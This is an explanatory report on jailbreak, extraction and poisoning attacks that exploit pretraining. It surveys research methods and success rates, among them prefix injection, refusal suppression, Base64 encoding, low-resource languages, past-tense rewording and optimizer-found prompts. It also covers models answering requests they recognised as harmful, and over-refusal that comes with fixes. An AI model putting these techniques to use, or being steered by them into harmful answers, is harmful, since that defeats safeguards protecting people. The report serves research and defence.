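# Attacks that exploit what a language model learned in pretraining

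## Pretraining, probability and what counts as an attack

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of what it can do comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents called a corpus. Developers gather most of the corpus from the web, and nobody reads more than a small fraction of it. The model can therefore reproduce or draw on much of what people have put online, including dangerous instructions, personal details and deliberate falsehoods.

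Attackers exploit pretraining in several ways. Some get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Others recover passages of its training text, use the model to work out private facts about people, or plant text online so that future models will learn from it. Researchers disagree about what makes these attacks possible, which matters because each explanation suggests a different fix.

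### How a model predicts text

A model handles text as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

To generate text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

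Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the scores, to reduce the average penalty for its predictions. The penalty at each position in the corpus is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this produces imitation. Suppose that the words "The bank was" occur many times in a corpus, followed by "closed" 78% of the time, "muddy" 12% and "steep" 10%. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities pays an average penalty of 0.68. A model that puts 98% on "closed" and 1% on each of the others does slightly better whenever "closed" comes up and far worse the rest of the time, for an average of 1.03. No assignment beats the corpus's own frequencies, and the same holds for any frequencies one cares to pick.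 Nothing in the penalty refers to whether a continuation is true, kind or safe to publish. (Most long stretches of text occur once or never, so a real model has to generalize from similar ones. That is also how it can answer questions nobody has asked before.)

Now put a sentence in front of the same three words.

| Text so far | closed | muddy | steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank was | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
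| We pulled the canoe ashore. The bank was | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The figures come from a weighted average. Suppose "closed" follows the phrase 96% of the time on pages about money and 6% of the time on pages about rivers. If four in five occurrences of the bare phrase come from pages about money, the probability of "closed" is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.06, or 0.78. The canoe raises the probability that the page is about rivers to, say, 95%, and the same calculation then gives about 0.11. The calculation describes the text that a real model learned to imitate, and the model need not contain any list of page types.

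A prompt only conditions the model, in the mathematical sense of the word. It leaves the weights unchanged and selects which of the model's many learned distributions the next token comes from. Whoever writes the prompt controls that selection, which makes the model both useful and open to attack.

### What a corpus contains

Few developers publish their pretraining corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models together with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, holds 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Reading one document a second would take more than 120 years. Web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens and academic PDFs 13.6%, and most of the rest is program code and mathematical web pages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04%. *SwaFlow* (2026), which also uses the corpus, counts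 6.35 trillion tokens because a different tokenizer splits the same text into more pieces.

The web pages started as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Automatic filters cut that to 38.7 billion, mostly for reasons unrelated to dangerous content. Rules on document length removed 40% of the starting pool, and rules on symbols removed another 22%. A blocklist of web addresses for spam and adult sites, the step that most directly targeted objectionable material, removed 0.9%. Removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion documents.

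Another program scored each remaining page for quality. Ettinger and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. They had built the scorer from examples of good question-answering and chat, so a high score means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. A clear and accurate page of dangerous instructions would presumably score well. None of the steps they describe tests whether a page is true or whether someone wrote it to influence a model.

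The team screened more closely for personal information, but it describes this filter only for the PDFs, and three quarters of the corpus is web pages. It used language models to find PDFs with government IDs, login details or sensitive facts linked to a named person, and then asked whether a document of that type was meant for the public. A bank statement would be removed, while a conference paper with its authors' names and employers could stay. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs then in the pool. The dataset card for the larger source collection, Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool*, lists sources and sizes but has no figures on harmful or personal content.

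Other open corpora give some idea of what gets through filtering. *Olmix* (2026) sorts the web text of DCLM, an earlier corpus whose filtering recipe the Olmo team largely followed, by topic and counts 68 billion tokens of adult content, 170 billion on crime and law and 393 billion on health. These counts don't measure harm, since most writing about crime is news or legal commentary. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) measures harm more directly. It used a language model to label three million pages sampled from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. The model marked as toxic 4.1% of the pages from Common Crawl, 2.11% of those from C4 and 3.9% of those from FineWeb, whose address blocklist the Olmo team also used. These rates depend on the labeling model and don't carry over directly to Dolma 3, but they suggest that blocklists remove only a modest part of what a stricter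 reader would.

Builders of later corpora often inherit these choices. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a project whose main purpose is to let outsiders audit the training run, combined four public sources of about 450 billion tokens and relied on their existing filtering. It added three filters, for educational score, for the license and size of code files, and for empty documents.

### What later training adds

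A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as on a page of exam problems. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with good replies, and the model learns to predict the replies, with the same penalty for errors as in pretraining. Preference tuning uses two replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

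Safety training uses these same methods to teach refusal. Its examples include harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually some harmless requests that look alarming, so that the model does not refuse everything.

All of this takes little data compared with pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues gave the smaller Olmo 3 assistant, which has 7 billion weights, two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, because they started from a version already tuned for step-by-step reasoning. The two rounds used 48.8 billion tokens, about 0.8% of the pretraining total. One round included 89,642 safety prompts and the other 110,295. Both sets came from the same three datasets, so they probably overlap a good deal. Even if every prompt is counted separately, there is only one safety example for about every 19,000 documents in the pretraining corpus. A later round of preference tuning added about 27,000 more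 safety prompts.

The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is a little blurred. Olmo 3 had a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between the two, and about 6% of those tokens were examples of following instructions.

Even a small dataset can change behavior a great deal, because it only has to redirect abilities that the model already has. On the team's own safety tests, the 7-billion-weight model scored 65.8 after its first round of supervised training and 89.5 after the second. Much of the dispute is about whether the change extends to requests unlike those in the training examples.

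### Goals and access

In this report, an attack is a deliberate attempt either to make a model reveal something that its developer, or the people whose information it learned, would want it to withhold, or to make it behave as an outsider chooses. The most basic difference between attacks is their goal, which determines how a tester can tell whether an attack worked.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | How to check for success |
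|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers (a jailbreak) | A real answer to a request that safety training taught the model to refuse | A person or program judges the reply |
| Training text (extraction) | Memorized passages, verbatim or nearly so | Compare the output with the corpus |
| Facts about people | Details such as where someone lives or works | Compare the output with known facts |
| Planted behavior (poisoning) | A model that acts as the attacker wants, often only when a certain phrase appears | Test the model with and without the phrase |

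Attacks also differ in the access they require. Most people can only chat with a model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune one on examples they upload, without handing over the weights. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 attack of this kind in which every uploaded example looked harmless, yet the tuned GPT-4 answered encoded harmful requests 99% of the time. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, an attacker can retrain at will and calculate exactly how each change to a prompt shifts the probabilities. An attacker can also reach the corpus without any contact with the model or its developer, by writing web pages that a crawler will later collect.

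### Measuring success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wanted. For extraction, counting successes is fairly mechanical once the researcher has set how long a match must be. For jailbreaks, the count depends heavily on the judge. Suppose three judges score the same 100 replies. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases finds none in 60 of them and reports a 60% success rate. A language model asked whether each reply really addresses the harmful request might accept 25 and reject the rest as vague or off topic. An expert who checks whether the instructions would work might accept 10.

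An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker with ten tries has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026), in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, survey 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers and list one of them twice, for one attempt and for ten. They do not rank the methods by success rate because the underlying papers used different target models, metrics and benchmarks. Success rates are therefore best compared within one study, for example between two models tested with the same prompts and judge.

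### Weaknesses of training and of generation

Zhou and colleagues sort the methods instead by the weakness that each exploits, and begin by asking when that weakness arises.

Some weaknesses come from training. Out-of-distribution attacks use forms of text that are scarce in the training data, such as languages with little written material online. Implicit-pattern attacks use habits of human conversation that the model learned from that data, such as role-play and deference to authority.

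Other weaknesses arise while the model generates its reply. A model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and attention-dilution attacks surround a harmful request with so much other material that the request carries less weight. Prefix-dependency attacks exploit the way a model writes one token at a time without revising earlier ones. Once a reply has begun by complying, it is more likely to continue complying.

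Of the 43 methods, 29 mainly exploit a weakness in training and 14 mainly exploit one in generation. This split helps defenders separate problems that call for different training from those that a check at run time might catch. It also relates to whether an attacker needs access to the weights. Methods that use the weights to control how a reply begins tend not to target closed models (a correlation of −0.53), as one would expect, since their calculations need weights that the owner keeps private.

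It sorts weaknesses better than it sorts attacks, though. By the survey's own labels, 30 of the 43 methods exploit something on both sides. Prefix dependency is hard to place cleanly in any case: writing one token at a time is a feature of generation, but the probabilities that tie a compliant opening to a compliant continuation come from training. And the training side lumps pretraining together with safety training, which is exactly where researchers part ways. Cui and colleagues had already set several of the rival explanations next to each other in 2024 without choosing among them. Including the attacks that are not jailbreaks, there are four main views:

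- Safety training is too narrow, so a model's abilities extend to kinds of input where its refusals do not (a failure known as mismatched generalization).
- Safety training makes harmful text less probable without removing it, so a suitable prompt can make it probable again.
- The stored knowledge is itself the exposure, because attackers can extract memorized passages and put the model's general knowledge to work against people.
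- Developers train on text that they have not vetted, so outsiders can shape a model by writing some of that text, which is poisoning.

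## The view that safety training covers too little of what the model learned

A model learns far more in pretraining than its safety training covers. It may learn to read ciphers, dozens of languages and most kinds of document, while the examples that teach it to refuse are typically plain requests in English. On this view, an attacker only needs to put a request in a form that the model understands but the safety examples don't include.

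### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the view its best-known statement. The term mismatched generalization is theirs.

They also proposed another cause of failure, competing objectives, which can occur even on familiar input. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In prefix injection, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase that looks harmless. The model tends to obey because developers penalize refusals of harmless instructions. It then tends to continue the answer because a refusal after such a phrase would be very unusual in the pretraining text. In refusal suppression, the prompt forbids the wording that refusals normally use.

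The two failures call for different remedies. More varied safety examples could in principle fix a gap in coverage. Wei and colleagues doubted that more data or larger models would remove a conflict between objectives, because the conflict is part of what training optimizes. They pointed to InstructGPT, the OpenAI method on which GPT-4's training built. It adjusts the model to maximize roughly this quantity:

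reward for the answer − β × (divergence from the starting model) − γ × (prediction penalty on pretraining text)

Here β and γ are positive numbers that the developer sets. The reward pushes the model toward refusing, while the last two terms keep it close to its earlier behavior, so training always trades safety against preserving that behavior. This part of the argument resembles the rival view that safety training only makes harmful text less probable.

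### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all long since replaced. They wrote or collected 30 ways of presenting a request, including a control that left it unchanged, and applied them to 32 harmful prompts. Half of the prompts came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's tests, so the developers had already had a chance to train against them. They read every reply and labeled it a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear. Wei and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, so their success rates are higher than a strict expert's would be.

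| Presentation of the request | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening phrase required | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting required instead | 6% | 0% |
| Usual refusal wording forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Only the answer encoded | 6% | 3% |
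| Best single attack | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks worked | 100% | 100% |

The paired rows are ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of an attack to see whether that part mattered. Replacing an agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting in the same place in the reply removed most of the effect on GPT-4. Reversing the rules against refusal wording removed the effect completely.

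The encoding was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It is the paper's main example of mismatched generalization, but the ablation suggests that this explanation is incomplete. If the attack worked only because the request was in an unfamiliar form, encoding the request alone should have produced most of the effect, and it produced little. Wei and colleagues took this to mean that the part of the answer already written helps determine whether the model refuses. Prefix injection also exploits this, so the Base64 attack seems to involve competing objectives as well.

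To check that the attacks were not tailored to the 32 prompts, they tried the best three on 317 more written by GPT-4. They did not look at these prompts while designing the attacks, and they included only prompts that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when no attack was used. The best single attack succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. The paper's headline figure of over 96% is the share of prompts on which at least one attack worked, so it applies to an attacker who can try several.

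GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, which left it more exposed to the attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models may gain new vulnerabilities along with new abilities. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weaker model used as a filter, for example, would be unable to flag a message it couldn't decode.

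Wei and colleagues partly acknowledged a weakness in their explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data, so the researchers could only infer that it contained no encoded requests. This inference can easily become circular if every successful attack is taken as proof that its form was missing from training. Testing the explanation requires evidence of what the training covered that does not depend on whether the attack worked.

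Researchers still sort attacks by these two failures, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third, lack of robustness, for kinds of harmful requests that have some examples in the safety data, but too few. The addition is sensible because coverage is a matter of degree.

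### What safety training may miss

Encodings are the simplest case because anyone can invent a new one, but an encoding only helps an attacker if the model can follow it. When Wei and colleagues wrote their prompts in a basic letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of them and real answers to 16%.

A model may also have read enough of a less-used language, such as Swahili, to answer a question in it without ever having seen a refusal in it. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, earlier researchers got GPT-4 to answer 79% of harmful requests translated into languages with little text online, compared with under 15% for widely used ones. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark called MultiJail, on which models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages.

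Safety training can also miss something much narrower than a language, such as a verb tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests. With 20 rewordings of each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 88%, and a single rewording was enough for 57%. Under a stricter judge, the 88% fell to 65%. Rewording in the future tense worked less well. It succeeded on 61% of requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for Sonnet in the past tense.

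Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the safety data contained few past-tense requests, but they also mention the possibility that a model learned to treat history as safe, because questions about how people once did something are usually harmless. In that case the model misclassifies a familiar form of question. An instruction to refuse such questions would also block many ordinary questions about history.

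Harmful requests can also vary in the type of document they ask for. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with 38% of harmful requests for an encyclopedia-style article, while Claude v1.3 refused them all. Placing the harmful request among unrelated instructions worked on 44% of prompts with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude.

Training on program code also gives attackers openings. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used an optimizer, a program that repeatedly swaps tokens in a prompt to make a chosen output more likely. Most of their attacks targeted the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The resulting prompts look like gibberish to a person, but many contain fragments of programming commands. The researchers suggest that the model treats code as a domain with its own rules, where it completes commands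 instead of conversing politely. They thought this would be hard to undo because web pages mix code with prose and developers want models that can program.

One test of this idea barred the optimizer from using code tokens. Attacks that made the model repeat its hidden instructions became harder to find but remained possible, so code helps but isn't necessary. The optimizer also repeatedly selected "glitch tokens", character strings that have their own entry in the model's vocabulary but seldom occur in its training text. Mismatched generalization doesn't explain these very well, because the model barely learned them and so has no special ability with them that its safety training failed to cover.

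### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Because training data is often secret, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained a small model on an artificial language so that they could control what safety training covered. Each input combined some text with symbols for tasks, and each task was a fixed rule for converting the text into an output. Certain pairings of task and text counted as unsafe, much as "design" becomes alarming when paired with "bomb" instead of "bicycle". Safety fine-tuning taught the model to answer the unsafe pairings with a blank.

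Researchers imitated mismatched generalization by giving some tasks a second symbol. The model learned both symbols for the same rule, but only one appeared in the safety examples. The model often complied with unsafe requests that used the other symbol.

They then looked at how fine-tuning had altered the weights. A layer of the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, a, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, W. Fine-tuning adds a small change, ΔW, so the layer now computes

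Wa + ΔWa

Jain and colleagues found that ΔWa, the change safety fine-tuning made to a layer's output, was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. The change was mostly in directions that the original weights, W, could not produce by themselves, so later layers could distinguish unsafe inputs and produce a refusal.

The simplest change of this sort has the form ΔW = uvᵀ, which makes ΔWa equal to (v·a)u. Here v acts as a detector, and u is the mark added to the layer's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v·a is 3.0 for a plainly worded harmful request and 0.1 for a recipe. If a disguised version of the harmful request scores 0.2, the layer handles it almost as it did before safety training. W still extracts the meaning, so the model can answer. This roughly matches the finding that the inputs of successful jailbreaks hardly activated ΔW.

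They also multiplied ΔW by a number greater than 1. This made a weakly fine-tuned model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs, which is good evidence that ΔW helps cause refusal.

The researchers analyzed only successful attacks, which limits what their comparison with safe inputs can show. An attack that strongly activated ΔW would probably have failed and been excluded from the sample. Their simulated competing-objectives attacks also left ΔW mostly inactive, so low ΔW activation alone does not show that an input was missing from the safety data. They found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but there they compared each base model with its finished chat version, a difference that includes all the other fine-tuning.

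A more recent test on real models suggests that the detector often responds too weakly rather than not at all. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open-weight models on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in languages that are common online and 43.9% in the rarest. To find out whether the models failed to register the harm, the researchers averaged the internal activations for harmful prompts in ten common languages and subtracted the average for harmless prompts, which gave a direction v. The harmfulness score of an activation h is h·v.

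In the rare languages, harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But all the scores had shifted downward, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range where the models refuse. Adding more of the direction v during generation restored many of the refusals.

This refines the original view. What the models learned about harm carries over to rare languages, at least in part, but the link between recognizing harm and refusing weakens. It also suggests a repair that needs few examples. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to adjust the threshold, and steered the model accordingly. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from about 34 percentage points without any intervention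 to 54.5. Earlier researchers had blamed a poor separation of harmful from harmless text in these languages, which may well explain part of why some harmful prompts still got through.

### Newer evidence on languages

If narrow coverage is the problem, newer models with broader training should have smaller gaps, and the leading developers' models do for plain requests. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran MultiJail on 13 mostly recent models and found unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. The difference was half a percentage point or less for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 2.8 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It was still 17.4 points for the small Llama 3.1. The leading developers may have added safety examples in more languages, or their models may have become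 better at applying refusals learned in one language to others, and the results fit either explanation.

Adding a jailbreak changes the results. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2025), Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter tested six models in ten languages, from English to Telugu. They sent 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark in three forms: plain, rewritten as statements in formal logic, and placed in a prompt previously optimized against GPT-4o. A second benchmark of 520 requests gave similar patterns. GPT-4o judged the answers, and native speakers checked samples in nine of the languages. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of unsafe answers across the ten languages.

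| Model | Plain | Formal logic | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3–8% | 44–65% | 5–82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5–6% | 2.5–29.5% | 0–47.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 2–39.5% | 27.5–63% | 71–99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 4–49.5% | 27–66.5% | 23.5–92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 6–54% | 30.5–74% | 60–98% |

Only GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 handled plain requests safely in every language. The open-weight models were much less safe in the rarer ones, which is the pattern that the 2023 view predicts. (Apart from Sonnet 4, all of these models date from 2024.)

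The optimized prompt produced much less orderly results. Sonnet 4 never gave unsafe answers in English, but it did so 45% of the time in Chinese, 44% in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. Chinese text is plentiful online, so a shortage of pretraining text can't be the reason. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic trained the model to resist known jailbreaks mainly in English. That would be the kind of coverage gap that Wei and colleagues described, but for a combination of language and technique, since Sonnet 4 reliably refused plain requests in Chinese.

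For some models, however, the usual safety ranking of languages was reversed. Averaged over the models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for formal logic, while Telugu went from third least safe to safest under both jailbreaks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow a complicated jailbreak better in a language they know well. Their measure may exaggerate the effect because it counts a confused model's garbled or irrelevant replies as safe.

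Lee and colleagues found something similar with Korean. Translating their jailbreak prompts from English lowered the average harm score by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. When they removed the jailbreak wording and asked directly, the gap shrank for closed models, and open models scored as more harmful in Korean than in English. Korean had therefore seemed safer partly because the jailbreaks were originally written in English.

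### Techniques in combination

If safety training teaches a model to resist particular techniques, combining those techniques might get past the training. Shida, Imai and Kansa tested this in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026) on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons about its safety rules before it answers. They used three techniques: presenting the request as an educational comparison, giving the model an expert role, and asking it to rate its own answer. They wrote ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm and reported how many kinds each attack succeeded on.

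| Techniques used | Kinds of harm, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 |
| Comparison and role | 2 |
| Role and self-rating | 3 |
| Comparison and self-rating | 5 |
| All three | 5 |

The paper reports these counts out of seven as success rates of 14.3% to 71.4%, which makes them sound more precise than they are. It describes all three techniques as weak individually but reports a result for only one of them alone. Self-rating might account for most of the effect, and adding the expert role to the other two techniques did not improve the results. The researchers attribute the effect to several simultaneous demands overloading the model's reasoning about safety, but they did not test this against the simpler possibility that the training data lacked such combinations.

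The older figures for Claude v1.3 are stronger evidence that combining techniques matters. Prefix injection worked on none of the 32 prompts, refusal suppression on about 5 and Base64 on about 12. Used separately, the three techniques therefore worked on at most 17 different prompts. Wei and colleagues' combination of the three worked on about 21, so it succeeded on at least four prompts where each technique alone had failed.

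Covering every case with safety training examples is very difficult. Ten attack techniques, used alone or together, give 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), even before the language or topic varies.

### Whether a fix carries over

If a gap comes from missing examples, adding them should close it, and in one experiment it did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. When these refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on related topics, up from 3%. When they made up 2%, the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked on 24% of the harmful ones.

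That fix carried over to new topics, but this doesn't show that it would carry over to new types of disguise. Many tests leave that harder question open. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, trains a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one, then tests it on new requests in the same type of disguise.

Results conflict when researchers try different disguises. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the 2023 study, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but it was still vulnerable to encodings and combinations of attacks. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a worse outcome for prompts that break off partway, which the model is inclined to finish. Training a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt made it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds.

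Some results count against this view. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that learns which attention heads (the model components that weigh earlier tokens) to strengthen or weaken. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data raised that to just 96.58%. Both versions wrongly refused about 10% of the requests in a test for excessive caution. Aziz and colleagues also found that their method, when calibrated on one rare language, worked almost equally well on others for Google's Gemma 2, though much less well for Llama 3.1.

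Both successful methods adjust how the model uses distinctions it already makes, whereas ordinary refusal training may teach it to react to surface features. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found such shortcuts in refusal-trained models, and got better results on unfamiliar attacks by training models to reason about each request. OpenAI took a related approach in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which teaches models the text of the company's safety rules and how to apply them before answering. The news site The Decoder describes an example in which a model decoded an encrypted request, recognized what the user was asking for and declined. This is close to the parity Wei and colleagues wanted, since the decoding ability that made the attack possible also helped the model refuse.

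Reasoning before answering did not reliably stop attacks that reword a harmful request in the past tense. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 20 rewordings raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 78%, though the model's answers were often less detailed than those of other models. In the summaries of its reasoning, the model often acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but then answered because the question was about history.

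## The view that harmful text keeps a place in the model's probabilities

A gap in the safety data doesn't easily explain why o1-preview would identify a request as possibly harmful and answer it anyway. Another view is that pretraining gives some probability to every kind of text in the corpus, including harmful instructions, and safety training lowers the probability of harmful text, but not to zero. Since a prompt changes the probability of everything that comes after it, an attacker can look for one that makes harmful text likely again.

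Some researchers have gone further and tried to prove that, under certain assumptions, such a prompt must exist.

### The model as a mixture

The best-known proof comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. (Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and it includes safety training.) They assume that every sentence s has a score B(s) for some kind of behavior, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's expected behavior score is the average over the sentences it might produce, weighted by their probabilities:

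B_P = Σ_s P(s) B(s)

They then write the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

This view splits the model's probability distribution into an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊. The weight of P₋ before any prompt is α. One way to make this split is to sort the sources of the training text into two groups by how their writers behave. In this picture, safety training makes α small.

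A prompt changes the weights, much as the canoe shifted the earlier example from banks toward rivers. After a prompt s, the odds of the ill-behaved part are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so text that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises them. The letter β stands for how much each sentence contributes. Wolf and colleagues call the two parts β-distinguishable if a sentence drawn from P₋ favors P₋ by more than β nats on average, however many sentences have come before it. (A nat is a unit of evidence, and k nats multiply the odds by eᵏ.)

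Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt supplies 2 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Suppose also that the ill-behaved part has an expected score of −0.8 and the well-behaved part 0.9.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved part | Expected behavior score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.86 |
| 7 | 55% | −0.03 |
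| 10 | 99.8% | −0.80 |

The model's behavior barely seems to change over the first five sentences, and then it flips. A tester who tried only short prompts would conclude that the model was safe.

Theorem 1 turns this into a general result. It requires the two parts to be β-distinguishable, and it requires the expected score of P₋ to stay at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Then, for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

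(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, this comes to 8.8, so nine sentences are enough. If safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about three and a half more sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

Wolf and colleagues proved similar results for several common precautions. If the developer places a fixed set of good instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker must write enough to outweigh them. A developer can also generate n replies and show only the best-behaved one, but this adds only log(n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, or about 2.3 sentences for 100 replies at β = 2 nats per sentence.

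### Estimates from a real model

To see whether real models behave this way, Wolf and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, from 2023. They could not extract an ill-behaved part from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy on disagreeable statements and used text sampled from that copy to prompt the ordinary chat model. The chat model's output moved toward the copy's within a few sentences. The fitted curve implied that about three sentences would be needed, close to what they observed. A standard set of instructions to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

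For the two behaviors they studied, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, their estimates of α ranged from about 1 in 66 million down to 1 in 10 trillion, and their estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20 nats. At 20 nats, a single sentence multiplies the odds by almost 500 million, so even a tiny α gives little protection.

The base model's β was only about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to tell apart from good behavior. These two effects would push the length of the sufficient prompt in opposite directions. If log(1/α) and β both tripled, the sufficient prompt would become slightly shorter.

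These estimates warrant caution because they describe the distance between a chat model and a copy trained to oppose it, and a part hidden inside the chat model might be much less distinct. Disagreeable opinions also differ greatly from working instructions for something dangerous, which a model has to know as well as be willing to write.

### Queries, concepts and possible responses

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reached a similar conclusion without needing a fixed β. They divide a prompt into a concept, the information the user wants (such as a tutorial on making a cake), and a query, the words around it. An attacker may reword the query but must keep the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, while the query affects how probable each is.

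They start with pretraining. Let h be the share of prompts in the corpus that have a harmful concept. The error is the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any set of responses and the probability that the set has in the world's text. With high probability, the average error on harmful prompts is no more than

(1/h) × (average error on the training text + ϱ)

Here ϱ accounts for the model having seen only a finite sample, and it shrinks as the corpus grows. Suppose h is 5% and the training error and ϱ are both 0.01. The error on harmful prompts is then at most 0.4. If 90% of the world's responses to such prompts are harmful, then on average at least 50% of the model's responses must be too. A model that has learned its corpus well will therefore also reproduce the harmful parts.

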